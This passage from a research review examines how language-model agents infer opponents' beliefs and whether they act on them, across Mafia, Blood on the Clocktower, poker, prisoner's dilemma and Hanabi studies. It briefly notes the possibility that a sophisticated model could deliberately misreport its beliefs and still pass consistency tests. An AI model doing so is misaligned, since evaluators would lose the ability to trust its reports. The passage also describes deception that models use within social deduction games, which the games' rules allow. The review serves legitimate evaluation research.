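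The Secret Mafia ranking is poor evidence even of skill at the game. In the final stage, 50.3% of games contained at least one error, such as an invalid move. The top-ranked agent built on a small model made errors in 4 of its 130 games, but other players made errors in 129 of them, and 61 ended because an opponent forfeited by making an error. Games cut short by errors lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with the usual 8 to 12. The organisers conclude that high-ranked agents benefited mainly from surviving other agents' failures.

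Some teams built agents that estimated other players' roles. Team Phoebus used one GPT-5-mini agent to estimate the probability of each player's role and another to choose what to do. This design won 70% of the team's test games, compared with 31.6% for a prompt with strategy advice. Team RLGaming had a small model keep notes and guess each player's role, and its win rate fell from 25% to 16.7%. After training on games by a stronger model, the same design won 45%. Win rates do not show whether the untrained model guessed badly or failed to use good guesses. Researchers could test how well models infer roles by using the released data, which include the discussions and roles from 6,214 games of Secret Mafia. They could stop a recorded game at any point, ask a model whom it suspects and score the answer against the assigned roles.

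Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, ranked newer models on 386 matches of Blood on the Clocktower, a more elaborate relative of Mafia in which players' roles give them special powers. Copies of one model played the good team and copies of another played the evil team. The good team had to execute the evil team's leader, the Demon. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, ranked first, about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6 from February. That gap corresponds to GPT-6 Astra winning about 92% of games between the two.

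The ranking is based on wins, but the players' messages and private reasoning show some of their beliefs. In one match, an evil player who could help his team even when dead suggested that the Demon accuse him. The Demon did so while posing as the Investigator, a good role that receives information about who is evil. The good team executed the accused player, and one of its members used a power to confirm that he had been evil. That member announced that the Demon's information "was real". The Demon became the most trusted player and went on to win.

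This is a clear case of successful deception, because a good player stated a false belief that the evil team had tried to create. But Patel chose the match because it was impressive, so it does not show how often such schemes work. In another match, an evil player realised she would become the Demon if the current one died, and reasoned privately that the good team "wouldn't have any way to know". Asking the good players to name their suspects before and after the execution would have tested that belief.

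### From a role to the next move

A crewmate can be certain, and correct, that a player is an impostor and still not know whom that player will kill next or which lie it will tell at the next meeting. *Confident at the moment of action* points out that the game assigns the role at the start, and the player neither chooses nor changes it. Evidence about a role can therefore accumulate over the whole game, whereas a plan may change after each meeting.

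Identifying a role does not always require theory of mind. A crewmate who sees a player commit a murder knows that the player is an impostor without reasoning about beliefs. AmongUs-X averages the scores of these witnesses with those of crewmates who had only testimony. Scoring the two groups separately would show more clearly how well the models reason about what others say.

Researchers could also use AmongUs-X to test how well agents predict one another's votes. This would take little extra work, because AmongUs-X already collects each agent's stated probability of voting for each player and the vote that follows. They would only need to ask agents for these predictions and score them against the stated probabilities and the actual votes.

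## Whether agents act on the beliefs they state

An agent can forecast its opponent's moves correctly and still not act on the forecast. Economists first studied this problem in people, and most tests of language models follow their method. The experimenter asks a player for the probability of each of the opponent's actions, then checks whether the player chose the best response to those probabilities.

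Nyarko and Schotter (2002), in *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs*, had people play a two-action game for 60 rounds and paid them for their forecasts of their opponent's actions under a proper scoring rule. People played the best response to their own forecast about three quarters of the time. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008), in *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, used 14 one-off games with three actions each, and people best-responded to their stated beliefs in just over half of them. Rey-Biel (2009), in *Equilibrium Play and Best Response to (Stated) Beliefs in Normal Form Games*, found that people did so about two thirds of the time in ten other three-action games.

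Part of the difference between these rates comes from the number of actions in each game. A player who picks at random will choose the best response to their forecast half the time with two actions and a third of the time with three. Nyarko and Schotter's players and Rey-Biel's were both about halfway from chance to perfect consistency, and Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's were a little over a quarter of the way.

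Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker also suggested why people's actions contradict their stated beliefs. Their players seemed to pay more attention to the opponent's incentives when stating beliefs than when choosing actions. Being asked for a belief may have prompted the thinking that produced it, so a mismatch does not necessarily mean that someone held a belief and ignored it.

The best-response rate also counts all mistakes equally. In matching pennies, a matcher who believes the opponent will play heads with probability *q* gives up 4*q* − 2 points on average by playing tails. That is 0.04 points if *q* is 0.51 and 1.6 points if *q* is 0.9, but each counts as one failure.

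### Predicting an opponent without exploiting it

Riemer and colleagues brought the problem to language models by distinguishing two abilities. *Literal theory of mind* is the ability to predict what others will do, and can be measured as the share of the opponent's moves that the agent predicts. *Functional theory of mind* is the ability to adapt to others during an interaction by responding rationally to their behaviour. The researchers measure this with *regret*, which is how many points per round the agent scores below the best possible play against that opponent.

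They also calculate the regret the agent would have had by always playing the best response to its own predictions. Any regret beyond that comes from not acting on those predictions.

The figures below come from the 100-round always-rock game described earlier, pooled with versions in which the opponent always plays paper or always plays scissors. A win adds 1 point and a loss subtracts 1, so a player who wins every round has a regret of 0 and one who moves at random has a regret of 1. For comparison, the first row gives the result for a small program that learns from a table of past results.

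| Player | Moves predicted | Regret | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table-keeping program | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.971 | 0.048 |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.857 | 0.119 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.074 | 0.544 |

Llama-2 70B predicted nearly every move and earned about 0.03 points a round. By acting on its predictions it would have earned about 0.95.

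The predictions are less impressive than their percentages suggest. Always forecasting that the opponent will repeat its last move would be right in at least 99 rounds out of 100, which is more accurate than any player in the table. A model trained to continue text can also predict another "rock" from a list of past moves without considering who is playing. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the players failed to use an easy prediction than that they are good at predicting.

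How researchers ask for a prediction also greatly affects its accuracy. Mixtral correctly predicted 96.7% of moves when Riemer and colleagues read its answer from the probabilities it assigned to the next word. It predicted 59.6% when it had to answer in a set format, and 33.5%, no better than guessing, when it wrote out its reasoning first.

Models still chose badly when the prediction was in their prompt. Mixtral's predictions were right 92% of the time, but its regret was still 0.643 when it received its own prediction before choosing. Llama-3 70B was told the move its opponent was about to make, so it only had to pick the move that beats it in rock-paper-scissors. Its regret was 0.238, or 0.153 when the prompt stressed maximising its reward. These are old models, and GPT-5.4 had much less trouble choosing a good move in hide-and-seek once it had its opponent's true belief.

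The last row of the table reverses the pattern. The DeepSeek model, which is trained to reason before answering, played slightly better than the table-keeping program. Its regret was 0.074, which means that it chose the winning move in at least 92% of rounds. Yet it predicted only 64% of the opponent's moves, and acting on those predictions would have made its play far worse. A test of its predictions alone would therefore have greatly underestimated its ability to exploit this opponent. It did much worse against an opponent that reacted to its moves. It predicted 38.6% of that opponent's moves, and its regret rose to 0.906, close to that of random play.

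### Agreement above chance

Repeating one action is an extreme way to play, and the best reply to it never changes. *Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) tested whether models' actions matched their stated beliefs in five games with hidden information, where the best action depends on what the opponent holds. It used three open-weight models with 12 to 14 billion parameters. At every decision, the model chose an action. In a separate call that did not show the action, it then gave probabilities for the opponent's hidden card, die, bid or pieces.

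Kuhn poker, the smallest of the games, shows how an action can be inconsistent with a stated belief. Each of two players puts in one chip and receives one card from a deck of jack, queen and king. Suppose the agent has the queen and the opponent bets another chip. Folding loses 1 chip. Calling wins 2 if the opponent has the jack and loses 2 if it has the king. If the agent puts the probability of the king at *k*, calling is worth 2 − 4*k* chips on average, which is better than folding whenever *k* is below 0.75. An agent that states a 60% chance of the king and then folds is not acting on that belief, because calling would lose only 0.4 chips on average.

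An agent that ignored its card would still pass this test some of the time. The chance of passing by luck at any decision is the number of best responses divided by the number of legal actions. In Kuhn poker there are always two actions and usually one is better, so the chance level is 0.50. In Liar's Dice, players each hide a die and take turns raising a bid about what all the dice show or challenging the last bid. An agent can have up to 12 legal actions, few of which are best, so the average chance level is 0.12. Dark Hex, a board game in which players cannot see each other's pieces, has up to four legal actions, but its chance level is also 0.50 because tied actions all count as best responses and some positions leave few legal moves.

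The next table shows how far above or below chance each model's actions agreed with its stated beliefs, with chance calculated on the same decisions. The results for Dark Hex and for Goofspiel, a card game based on bidding, each rest on one opponent per model, because Kingston and colleagues withheld scores where the test could not work.

| Game | Legal actions | Chance level | Qwen2.5-14B | Mistral-Nemo 12B | OLMo-2-13B |
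|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 2 | 0.50 | +0.13 | +0.17 | +0.02 |
| Leduc poker | 2–3 | 0.47 | +0.15 | +0.07 | +0.12 |
| Goofspiel | 2–4 | 0.41 | +0.23 | +0.08 | −0.36 |
| Liar's Dice | 1–12 | 0.12 | +0.30 | +0.07 | −0.04 |
| Dark Hex | 1–4 | 0.50 | −0.06 | −0.15 | withheld |

After accounting for chance, Qwen acted on its stated beliefs more consistently in Liar's Dice than in Kuhn poker. It did so in 44% of its decisions in Liar's Dice, 30 points above chance, and in 63% in Kuhn poker, only 13 points above chance.

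Even a positive margin can be a coincidence. In Kuhn poker, OLMo always chose the same action when it had the same legal actions, whatever its prompt said about its card or the betting, so its actions could agree with its beliefs only by accident. Kingston and colleagues therefore recalculated the margins using only the pairings of game and opponent in which a model's action responded to the situation in more than half of its decisions. The margin was 0.19 for Qwen, 0.17 for Mistral and −0.04 for OLMo, although the Mistral and OLMo figures come from only four pairings each.

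Across all the games with usable scores, the models were 5% to 24% of the way from chance to full consistency. People in the three economics experiments were between a quarter and a half of the way. The games differ too much for an exact comparison, but these small models seem less consistent than people.

The models' stated beliefs were also poor. Kingston and colleagues compared them with the probabilities that follow from Bayes' rule if the opponent plays an equilibrium strategy. They measured distance as the amount of probability that would have to move to make the two match, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. The stated beliefs were 0.25 to 0.29 away. Spreading the probability evenly gave a distance of about 0.35, but keeping the probabilities from before the first move gave only about 0.2, so the models would have done better by ignoring the opponent's actions. Only one of the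 four opponents played the equilibrium strategy, but the comparison is fairer than that suggests because the models were told to assume an opponent that nobody could exploit.

That instruction creates a different problem, because the prompt for the action did not describe the opponent at all. A model might therefore have chosen its action for one kind of opponent and stated its belief about another. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker suspected something similar of people. Kingston and colleagues name this mismatch as the main alternative explanation for the low agreement and plan to repeat the test with matching prompts.

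### Tests that do not assume what the agent wants

A best-response test assumes that the agent is trying to maximise its points. An agent that cares about fairness or dislikes risk could act on its belief and still fail the test. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows what researchers can test without assuming a particular goal. Its experiments were about medical diagnosis, but the reasoning applies to any decision under uncertainty.

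They derive two conditions. First, a stated probability should reflect everything the agent knows about the unknown fact, so the agent's action should not help researchers who already know that probability predict the truth any better. If it does, the agent knows something it left out of its statement. Second, as the stated probability of an illness rises, the agent should shift towards actions that make more sense if the patient is ill.

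Yamin and colleagues asked four models for a probability in one conversation and a diagnosis in another. Asking people about their beliefs can change what they do next, and using separate conversations avoids this effect. The first condition failed in all 16 combinations of model and medical task, though mostly by small amounts. Adding the action reduced the error in predicting the patient's true condition by about 15% for Llama-4 Scout, but by only 5% or 6% for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning. On the second condition, choices clearly shifted the right way in 9 of the 16 combinations and the wrong way in one.

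Passing both tests would not prove that a model means what it says, because, as Yamin and colleagues note, a sophisticated enough model could deliberately misreport its beliefs and still pass. But the first condition is still useful. In a game, researchers could test it by checking whether an agent's move improves a prediction of the opponent's move once the agent's forecast is known. The condition also helps describe the DeepSeek model that played rock-paper-scissors so well, since its moves revealed more about what the opponent would do next than its forecasts did.

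The most favourable evidence comes from *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026), in which nine models answered 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: kidney disease, the results of social science experiments, and Werewolf. In the Werewolf cases, the model read a recorded game from the point of view of an innocent player and answered questions about whether a certain player was the werewolf. It stated how likely this was in three of the questions, each in a different format, and made decisions in the other 13.

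Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets of three. In one version, the instruction was to act if the probability *p* that a player was the werewolf was above one third. Another offered a bet that won 2 points if the player was the werewolf and lost 1 if not. In the remaining version, missing a werewolf was twice as bad as accusing an innocent player. An agent that maximises its expected result should give the same answer in all three, because 2*p* − (1 − *p*) is positive only when *p* is above one third.

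Smolin and Wilder then tested whether a single number for each case, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, could account for all 16 answers. For the most capable models it largely could. When they inferred the number from some answers and used it to predict the others, they ranked pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In the best models, the model's stated probability alone gave them over 90% of the above-chance performance they got from using all the other answers. In weak models it gave them much less.

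The weaker models also changed their decisions with the wording, and often acted only at a higher probability when the decision was presented as a bet. Their answers still rose and fell with an underlying belief, but the numbers they stated did not match the rules they were told to apply. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models that Smolin and Wilder examine in detail here, came closest to following the rules.

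This kind of consistency doesn't require true beliefs, so a model that suspected the wrong player in every game would still score very well if it voted and bet accordingly. The decisions were also easier to connect to a belief than most moves in a game, because the prompt often supplied the rule for doing so. The games were already over, so the votes had no effect on them.

Smolin and Wilder also had two models reason about each case several times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers for a case came from which piece of reasoning it had just written. So if an agent's belief is collected in a separate conversation, after fresh reasoning, it can disagree with the agent's move because the two pieces of reasoning reached different conclusions. Asking for both the move and the belief after the same reasoning would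 remove this source of disagreement, but one answer might influence the other.

Agents' actions match their stated beliefs most closely when capable models answer yes-or-no questions that depend on one probability, and least closely when small or old models have to compare the payoffs of several actions. Because both the models and the tasks differ, neither the favourable nor the unfavourable studies can show how much of the gap is due to each.

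*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) compares the same model, GPT-5.4 mini, in games with two and three actions. The model played games with randomly chosen payoffs and also stated how likely the opponent was to choose each action. With two actions, playing the best response to its stated belief would have raised its expected payoff in 8.5% of cases. With three actions, it would have done so in 28.1%. A player choosing at random would also miss the best action more often with three actions, but its rate would rise only from a half to two thirds, while the model's rate more than tripled. So the difficulty of the task matters even for a fairly recent model, though this one was not using extended reasoning.

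### Reading beliefs from activations

When an agent's action does not fit its stated belief, the error may be in the statement rather than the action. Sobotka and colleagues looked for a more direct measure of belief in the models' *activations*, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They used a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a particular piece of information from those numbers.

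For each game, they stopped the model at the end of the prompt, just before it would choose its action, and recorded the activations in one of its layers. They did this for thousands of games in which they knew the truth, such as the probability that the opponent played action A. They trained the probe on about two thirds of the games and tested it on the rest. They used a linear probe, which can only form weighted sums of the activations, because a more powerful classifier might solve the problem itself instead of reading out the model's solution. They also asked the model the same question in words.

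The models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, played games with random payoffs, a three-player version of Kuhn poker, and The Chameleon, in which one player has to bluff because it does not know a secret word. The probes were more accurate than the models' own answers for four of the five things tested: the opponent's strategy, the equilibrium of the game, an opponent's card and the identity of the bluffing player. The exception was the secret word. Sobotka and colleagues could not train a probe for it in the usual way, so they used a cruder readout.

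They conclude that the models hold better beliefs than they report. The comparison doesn't quite support this, because the probe had a large advantage. It was trained on thousands of right answers, from which it learned what range of opponents to expect and how to express an estimate as a number. The model had to answer without that training. A model whose stated probabilities were sensible but badly scaled would score worse than its own probe, and Smolin and Wilder found signs of bad scaling in weaker models.

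Because the opponent's past moves are in the prompt, a probe might only be counting moves recorded in the activations, rather than detecting something the model has inferred. Sobotka and colleagues checked this by training an equally simple predictor on the raw facts of the game. It predicted the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe did, which makes sense because the strategy is roughly the frequency of each move. It did no better than chance on the equilibrium and the opponent's type, while the probe did much better. This is good evidence that the model itself had computed something about the equilibrium and the opponent's type, but little evidence that it had done so for the opponent's strategy.

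A successful probe shows that the activations contain information in a simple form, but not that the model uses this information, let alone believes it in any ordinary sense. Sobotka and colleagues call what their probes recover "internal beliefs", but say that they mean the most accurate estimate available from the activations and do not assume that it guides the model's choices.

Sobotka and colleagues tested whether the model's estimate of its opponent influences its choices by *steering*, which means adding the direction the probe had learned to the model's activations to push it towards a different belief about the opponent. They then compared its choices with those it made when that belief was true. In the games with random payoffs, steering moved the choices closer to those in about 70% of trials, where 50% would be chance. For gpt-oss in poker, the result was about 50%. These results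 show that the information has only a weak effect on the model's actions. The models may hardly use their estimate of the opponent, or they may store the estimate they do use in a more complicated form that the probe's direction only partly captures. Sobotka and colleagues count both as failures to turn available information into action.

The payoffs are stronger evidence because they do not depend on steering. In about 95% of games with random payoffs, the best response to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's own play. Llama 3.1 70B closed about a third of the gap between random and optimal play, and acting on the probe's estimate would have closed 96% of the rest. A simple count of the opponent's moves would have done nearly as well as the probe in these games, so the result is weaker evidence about hidden beliefs than about how badly the models used the move history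 they could see. The models also fell short of the best response to the beliefs they stated in words.

One reason an agent can fail to act on its stated beliefs is that it favours an action's label. Llama often gave the best response a probability above 0.9 when it was labelled "A", but a much lower and more variable probability when it was labelled "B". Llama still favoured "A" when the researchers listed "B" first. Writing the probe's estimate into the prompt weakened this preference but did not reliably raise payoffs. Researchers testing whether an agent acts on its beliefs therefore need to vary the action labels, or they may measure a preference for a label instead.

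Outsiders cannot probe closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Sobotka and colleagues compared these models' stated beliefs with the truth. When the two models reasoned before answering, they stated much more accurate beliefs than the open models in almost every test, and the preference for a letter mostly disappeared. The large gap between probed and stated beliefs may therefore be typical of models that answer without reasoning first.

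### Good play against an unidentified opponent

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they act, so researchers can also follow a belief as it forms. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, did this with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which played 250 games of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each 30 rounds long. They cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and asked it, in multiple-choice form, which of five strategies the opponent was following and what it would do itself. They took the answers from the probabilities it gave each option. This method needs no training on right answers, so it is closer to a stated belief than to the probes above.

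The next table shows how often the model identified its opponent by the end of its reasoning, and the average probability it gave to the best action before and after reasoning. Random guessing would identify the opponent 20% of the time.

| Opponent | Identified | Best action, before reasoning | Best action, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 88% | 0.27 | 0.83 |
| Always defects | 96% | 0.34 | 0.94 |
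| Random | 26% | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| Grim (defects forever after one defection) | 21% | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| Tit for tat (copies the last move) | 51% | 0.71 | 0.35 |

The model played nearly as well against the random opponent as it did against opponents it recognised almost every time. Tirapongprasert and colleagues found that the model tended to defect when it was unsure. Against an opponent that cooperates half the time, defecting earns an average of 3 points and cooperating earns 1.5, so the model's default happened to be the better choice and it could play well without identifying its opponent.

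The same default worked badly against tit for tat, where the best action is to cooperate. The score of 0.88 against grim is also misleading, because once the model has defected, grim defects for the rest of the game and defecting becomes the best reply. Much of the high score probably comes from the rounds after the model's first defection, when each player earned 1 point a round instead of the 3 that both would have earned by cooperating.

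Some wrong identifications came from limited information rather than faulty reasoning. The prompt showed only the last ten rounds, and if both players defected in all ten, tit for tat, grim and a player that always defects look exactly alike. But in 95% of the rounds where the model misidentified tit for tat, it had the right answer earlier in its reasoning and then abandoned it.

Beliefs did seem to matter where the default was wrong. The model cooperated more with tit for tat when it had correctly identified that strategy. It also tended to settle on an answer about the opponent first, and on what to do only near the very end. Tirapongprasert and colleagues describe the beliefs as guiding the decision without being its only cause. The evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim, because something else in the reasoning could have changed both answers.

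Sobotka and colleagues also found good play alongside poor identification of the opponent. They told models that the opponent was one of two types and made the types progressively harder to tell apart. In the hardest version, neither probes nor direct questions recovered the type well. Yet Llama 3.1 70B chose the best response to the true type 94% of the time, more often than in the easier versions. It may have been reacting directly to the opponent's past moves and the payoffs, without working out the type.

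All these tests give the agent its evidence and then measure how it uses that evidence. In a persuasion task that Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) describe in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, the agent sometimes had to find out for itself what the other party knew and wanted. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview planned better than people when it was told these things in advance, but worse when it had to ask. A test that supplies a complete history and compares the forecast with the next move would not detect this weakness in seeking the information that a good forecast needs.

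## How LLM judges score predictions of intent

Researchers can use an LLM judge's scores for predictions of a stated intent either to test a model or to train it. *LLM-HANABI* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models understand each other's hints in a card game. *Strat-Reasoner* (He, Lai and colleagues, 2026) used the judge's scores to train a model.

### Reading hints in Hanabi

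In Hanabi, two to five players work together to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. The team's score is the sum of the highest cards on the stacks, so the maximum is 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses a hint token to point out every card of one colour or one number in a teammate's hand. The team starts with eight tokens and gets one back for each discard. The team loses one of its three lives each time someone plays a card out of order, and the game ends when all three are gone.

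A hint contains very little information, so the receiver has to work out why a teammate gave it. Pointing out a 1 early in the game usually means "play this". Pointing out a 5 may mean "don't discard this", because the deck has only one 5 of each colour.

Liang and colleagues collect three short texts about each hint:

1. The hinter writes its *rationale*, the reason for giving the hint.
2. The hinter also writes how it expects the receiver to interpret the hint.
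3. The receiver writes why it thinks it got the hint, and its prompt tells it to base its next move on this interpretation.

After the game, an LLM judge gives two scores from 0 to 10. The *first-order score* measures how well the receiver's interpretation matches the intent stated in the hinter's rationale. The *second-order score* measures how well the hinter's expectation matches the receiver's interpretation. Suppose the hinter wants the receiver to play a red 1 and expects the receiver to see this, but the receiver writes that it should keep the card for later. Both scores will be low, because the receiver misread the hint and the hinter didn't foresee the misreading.

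Neither score depends on what the receiver does next. A receiver that writes "they want me to play this card" and then discards it still gets full marks.

Liang and colleagues tested 14 models, each in 30 to 50 five-player games, and reported all scores on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | First-order score | Second-order score | Game score | Game score in points out of 25 |
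|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.1 | 68.3 | 30.0 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.8 | 72.5 | 28.6 | 7.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 86.7 | 65.3 | 25.6 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 72.6 | 54.5 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.7 | 69.8 | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0 | 20.7 | 3.5 | 0.9 |

### A score of 87 beside a score of 30

DeepSeek-R1 had the highest first-order score and the highest game score of all 14 models, yet its game score was only 30. The two scores measure different things, and their scales look similar but aren't comparable, so the scores don't show that the model understood nearly every hint and still played badly.

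A first-order score of 87 is an average mark, not the share of hints that the receiver understood. Liang and colleagues don't report a baseline score for a receiver with no insight into the hinter's intent. Many hints mean either "play this" or "keep this", and the receiver knows which cards the hint refers to, so a stock interpretation would often come close to the rationale. Llama 3.1 8B's first-order score was 62, even though its teams averaged less than one point a game. Researchers could estimate the baseline by having the judge compare each interpretation with the rationale for a different hint. Liang and colleagues don't name the judge model or print its instructions.

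The game score is low partly because of the set-up. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on Hanabi with two to five players. With a simple prompt, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 14.2 points out of 25 in two-player games and had the best score of any model in five-player games. The best models overall averaged about 15, well short of human experts. Small changes to the prompt also made a large difference. In repeated runs of a single five-player deal, Grok-3-mini's average ranged from 12.2 to 16.1 points depending on the prompt.

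Several features of LLM-Hanabi could have lowered its game scores. The prompt shows a player the last ten actions but not what teammates already know about their own cards, and Ramesh and colleagues found that agents without this information gave redundant hints. The prompt also specifies the number in a hint as "an integer from 0 to 4", although the cards run from 1 to 5. The games also seem to have ended early. DeepSeek-R1's games lasted 26 rounds on average, and in the prompt's example a round is one player's turn. The deck runs out only after the team has played or discarded 25 cards, and hints take extra turns, so most games probably ended before the deck ran out.

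Some of the gap is still likely to be real. Besides understanding hints, a good Hanabi player has to choose useful ones, remember what everyone knows and decide which cards are safe to discard, and the first-order score measures none of these other skills.

### What 14 models can show

Across the 14 models, game scores correlated more strongly with first-order scores (0.76) than with second-order scores (0.58). Liang and colleagues conclude that interpreting a partner's rationale matters more for collaboration than higher-order reasoning, and recommend that developers focus on interpreting rationales.

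There are too few models to support this ranking. Each model contributes one point to each correlation, so the 95% intervals are wide, running from about 0.38 to 0.92 for first-order scores and from about 0.07 to 0.85 for second-order scores. Overlapping intervals do not rule out a difference, but a test that accounts for both correlations coming from the same models gives a *p*-value of about 0.1, so chance could easily explain the gap. The two judge scores also have a correlation of 0.84 with each other, calculated from the published averages, which makes it hard to separate their effects.

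The link between first-order scores and game scores is better supported, but its cause is unclear. A more capable model will probably play better and write clearer explanations, which are easier for a judge to match. The models also fall into two groups: six scored between 3 and 8 in the game, and eight scored between 19 and 30. Llama 3.3 70B is in the lower group, although its first-order score is nine points higher than that of Qwen3-30B, which scored almost three times as much in the game.

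Comparing hints within one model's games would remove most of the influence of general ability. Researchers could check whether receivers played the right card more often after interpretations that the judge scored highly. LLM-Hanabi already records the texts and moves needed for this comparison.

### Turning the judge's score into a reward

Strat-Reasoner trains Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on turn-based two-player games. Two separately trained versions of the model play each other, and each learns only from its own side of the game. Before every move, the model reasons freely and then fills in a form with its chosen action and four other fields. Three of those fields contain its beliefs about the opponent, and an LLM judge scores these beliefs after the game.

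| Field, at turn *t* | What the agent writes | What the judge compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| OpponentIntent | What the opponent intended with its last move | The opponent's MyIntent at turn *t* − 1 |
| OpponentPrediction | What the opponent expects the agent to do now | The opponent's MyPrediction at turn *t* − 1 |
| MyIntent | What the agent intends with its own move | Nothing, but it serves as a target for the opponent's next guess |
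| MyPrediction | What the opponent will do next | The opponent's actual move at turn *t* + 1 |

Of the three comparisons, only MyPrediction is compared with a move. OpponentIntent is compared with a stated intent, and OpponentPrediction, a second-order belief, is compared with a forecast that the opponent wrote down. Similar matched forecasts would have been available in Payne's nuclear crisis games.

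The judge is Qwen3-4B itself, in its original form before training. It sees a short description of the game and the two texts but not the state of the board, and it returns a number from 0 to 1 without giving reasons. Its instructions set out four bands:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0.0–0.3 | Completely inconsistent: the wrong direction, or unrelated |
| 0.3–0.6 | Partially correct, but missing key points |
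| 0.6–0.8 | Mostly accurate, with minor differences |
| 0.8–1.0 | Highly consistent or an exact match |

He and colleagues argue that this is an easy job for a small model, because the judge only has to compare two short statements and need not work out a good move. (They had six evaluators score sample comparisons, and they print the results for one pair of sentences.)

Under the printed instructions, the judge scores how well a prediction matches the opponent's "actual stated intent". This wording fits the first comparison but not the last, where the target is a move. A judge may also give partial credit to a tic-tac-toe prediction that names the wrong square if the rest of the sentence sounds similar, whereas a simple check against the move would mark it wrong.

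The score for a turn is the average of the three comparisons:

*S* = (*S*<sub>intent</sub> + *S*<sub>second-order</sub> + *S*<sub>next action</sub>) / 3

An agent can therefore earn two thirds of the available marks without predicting a single move correctly.

To use *S* in training, He and colleagues adapt group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning for language models. In GRPO, the model answers the same prompt several times, and training makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. The number that says how strongly to push an answer up or down is its *advantage*. At each turn, Strat-Reasoner samples *M* versions of the agent's reasoning and move, scores each one, and calculates

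*A*<sub>judge</sub> = (*S* − mean of the *M* scores) / (standard deviation of the *M* scores)

The model also has to learn to win, so there is a second advantage based on the rewards from the game. It is the total reward from that turn onwards minus the average for the same role across the training batch. The final advantage combines the two:

*A* = *A*<sub>return</sub> + *ω* × *A*<sub>judge</sub>

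In the main experiments, *M* is 2 and the weight *ω* is 0.2. The judge's score counts only for the turn in which the agent earned it, because good predictions later in a game do not show that an earlier move was good.

### What the training achieved

He and colleagues trained the model on three small games and tested it on each. In tic-tac-toe, the opponents were two versions of a search program, one that chooses a move by simulating 100 possible continuations and one that simulates 1,000. In Kuhn poker, the opponent was a program that plays the exact equilibrium strategy. The third game was MiniHanabi, a cut-down version of Hanabi with a maximum score of four. Each result in the table is a normalised score averaged over more than 500 games. Where there are two numbers, the first is for moving first and the second for moving second.

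| Model | Tic-tac-toe, 100 simulations | Tic-tac-toe, 1,000 simulations | Kuhn poker | MiniHanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 65.2 / 69.6 | 66.8 / 69.0 | 70.7 / 70.2 | 58.5 |
| MARSHAL | 73.5 / 81.6 | 76.1 / 81.2 | 75.1 / 73.9 | 77.1 |
| Strat-Reasoner | 90.8 / 81.8 | 77.6 / 73.1 | 94.0 / 90.5 | 80.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 88.8 / 89.7 | 82.1 / 87.1 | 77.7 / 86.6 | 86.0 |

He and colleagues compared their model, Strat-Reasoner, with models trained by two self-play methods. *MARSHAL* uses both cooperative and competitive games, while *SPIRAL* uses games where one player's gain is the other's loss. Strat-Reasoner beat SPIRAL in every test and MARSHAL in all but one. When moving second against the stronger tic-tac-toe program, Strat-Reasoner scored eight points lower than MARSHAL.

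The training clearly improved play, and some of the improvement carried over to new games. For example, the model trained on tic-tac-toe scored 70.4 and 70.3 at Connect Four against the weaker search program, while the untrained model scored 63.2 and 57.0. But neither set of results shows that the model became better at understanding opponents.

In Kuhn poker, an agent can get the best possible expected result against an equilibrium opponent by playing the equilibrium strategy itself, without predicting anything. Strat-Reasoner's large gain there therefore shows only that it learned to make fewer mistakes. The tic-tac-toe opponents choose their moves by search and write no account of their intent, so the test results cannot show whether the model learned to infer intent from moves. The 100-simulation program was also the opponent used to decide when to stop training, which may have favoured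 the trained model in its results against that program.

MiniHanabi is the most relevant game, because both players are language models and each has to interpret the other's hints. He and colleagues also used it to test which parts of the method matter. When the model filled in the form but got no reward from the judge, its returns did not rise above the baseline. When the judge's raw score served directly as the advantage, training became unstable and returns got worse. The full method did much better than either variant.

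This is good evidence that the judge's score helped the model learn MiniHanabi, but it does not show why. The model may have improved because it understood its partner better, or because it received feedback at every turn instead of only from the game. Ramesh and colleagues used GRPO to train a related model of the same size, rewarding it according to a language model's rating of each possible move. Its average score in full Hanabi rose by 7.5 points out of 25, even though the reward did not score beliefs about a partner. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train a version of Strat-Reasoner in which the judge compares each guess with the stated intent from a different game, much as Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 mismatched beliefs. If returns rose just as much, the improvement could not be due to the content of the intent.

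He and colleagues also varied the weight on the judge's score in MiniHanabi.

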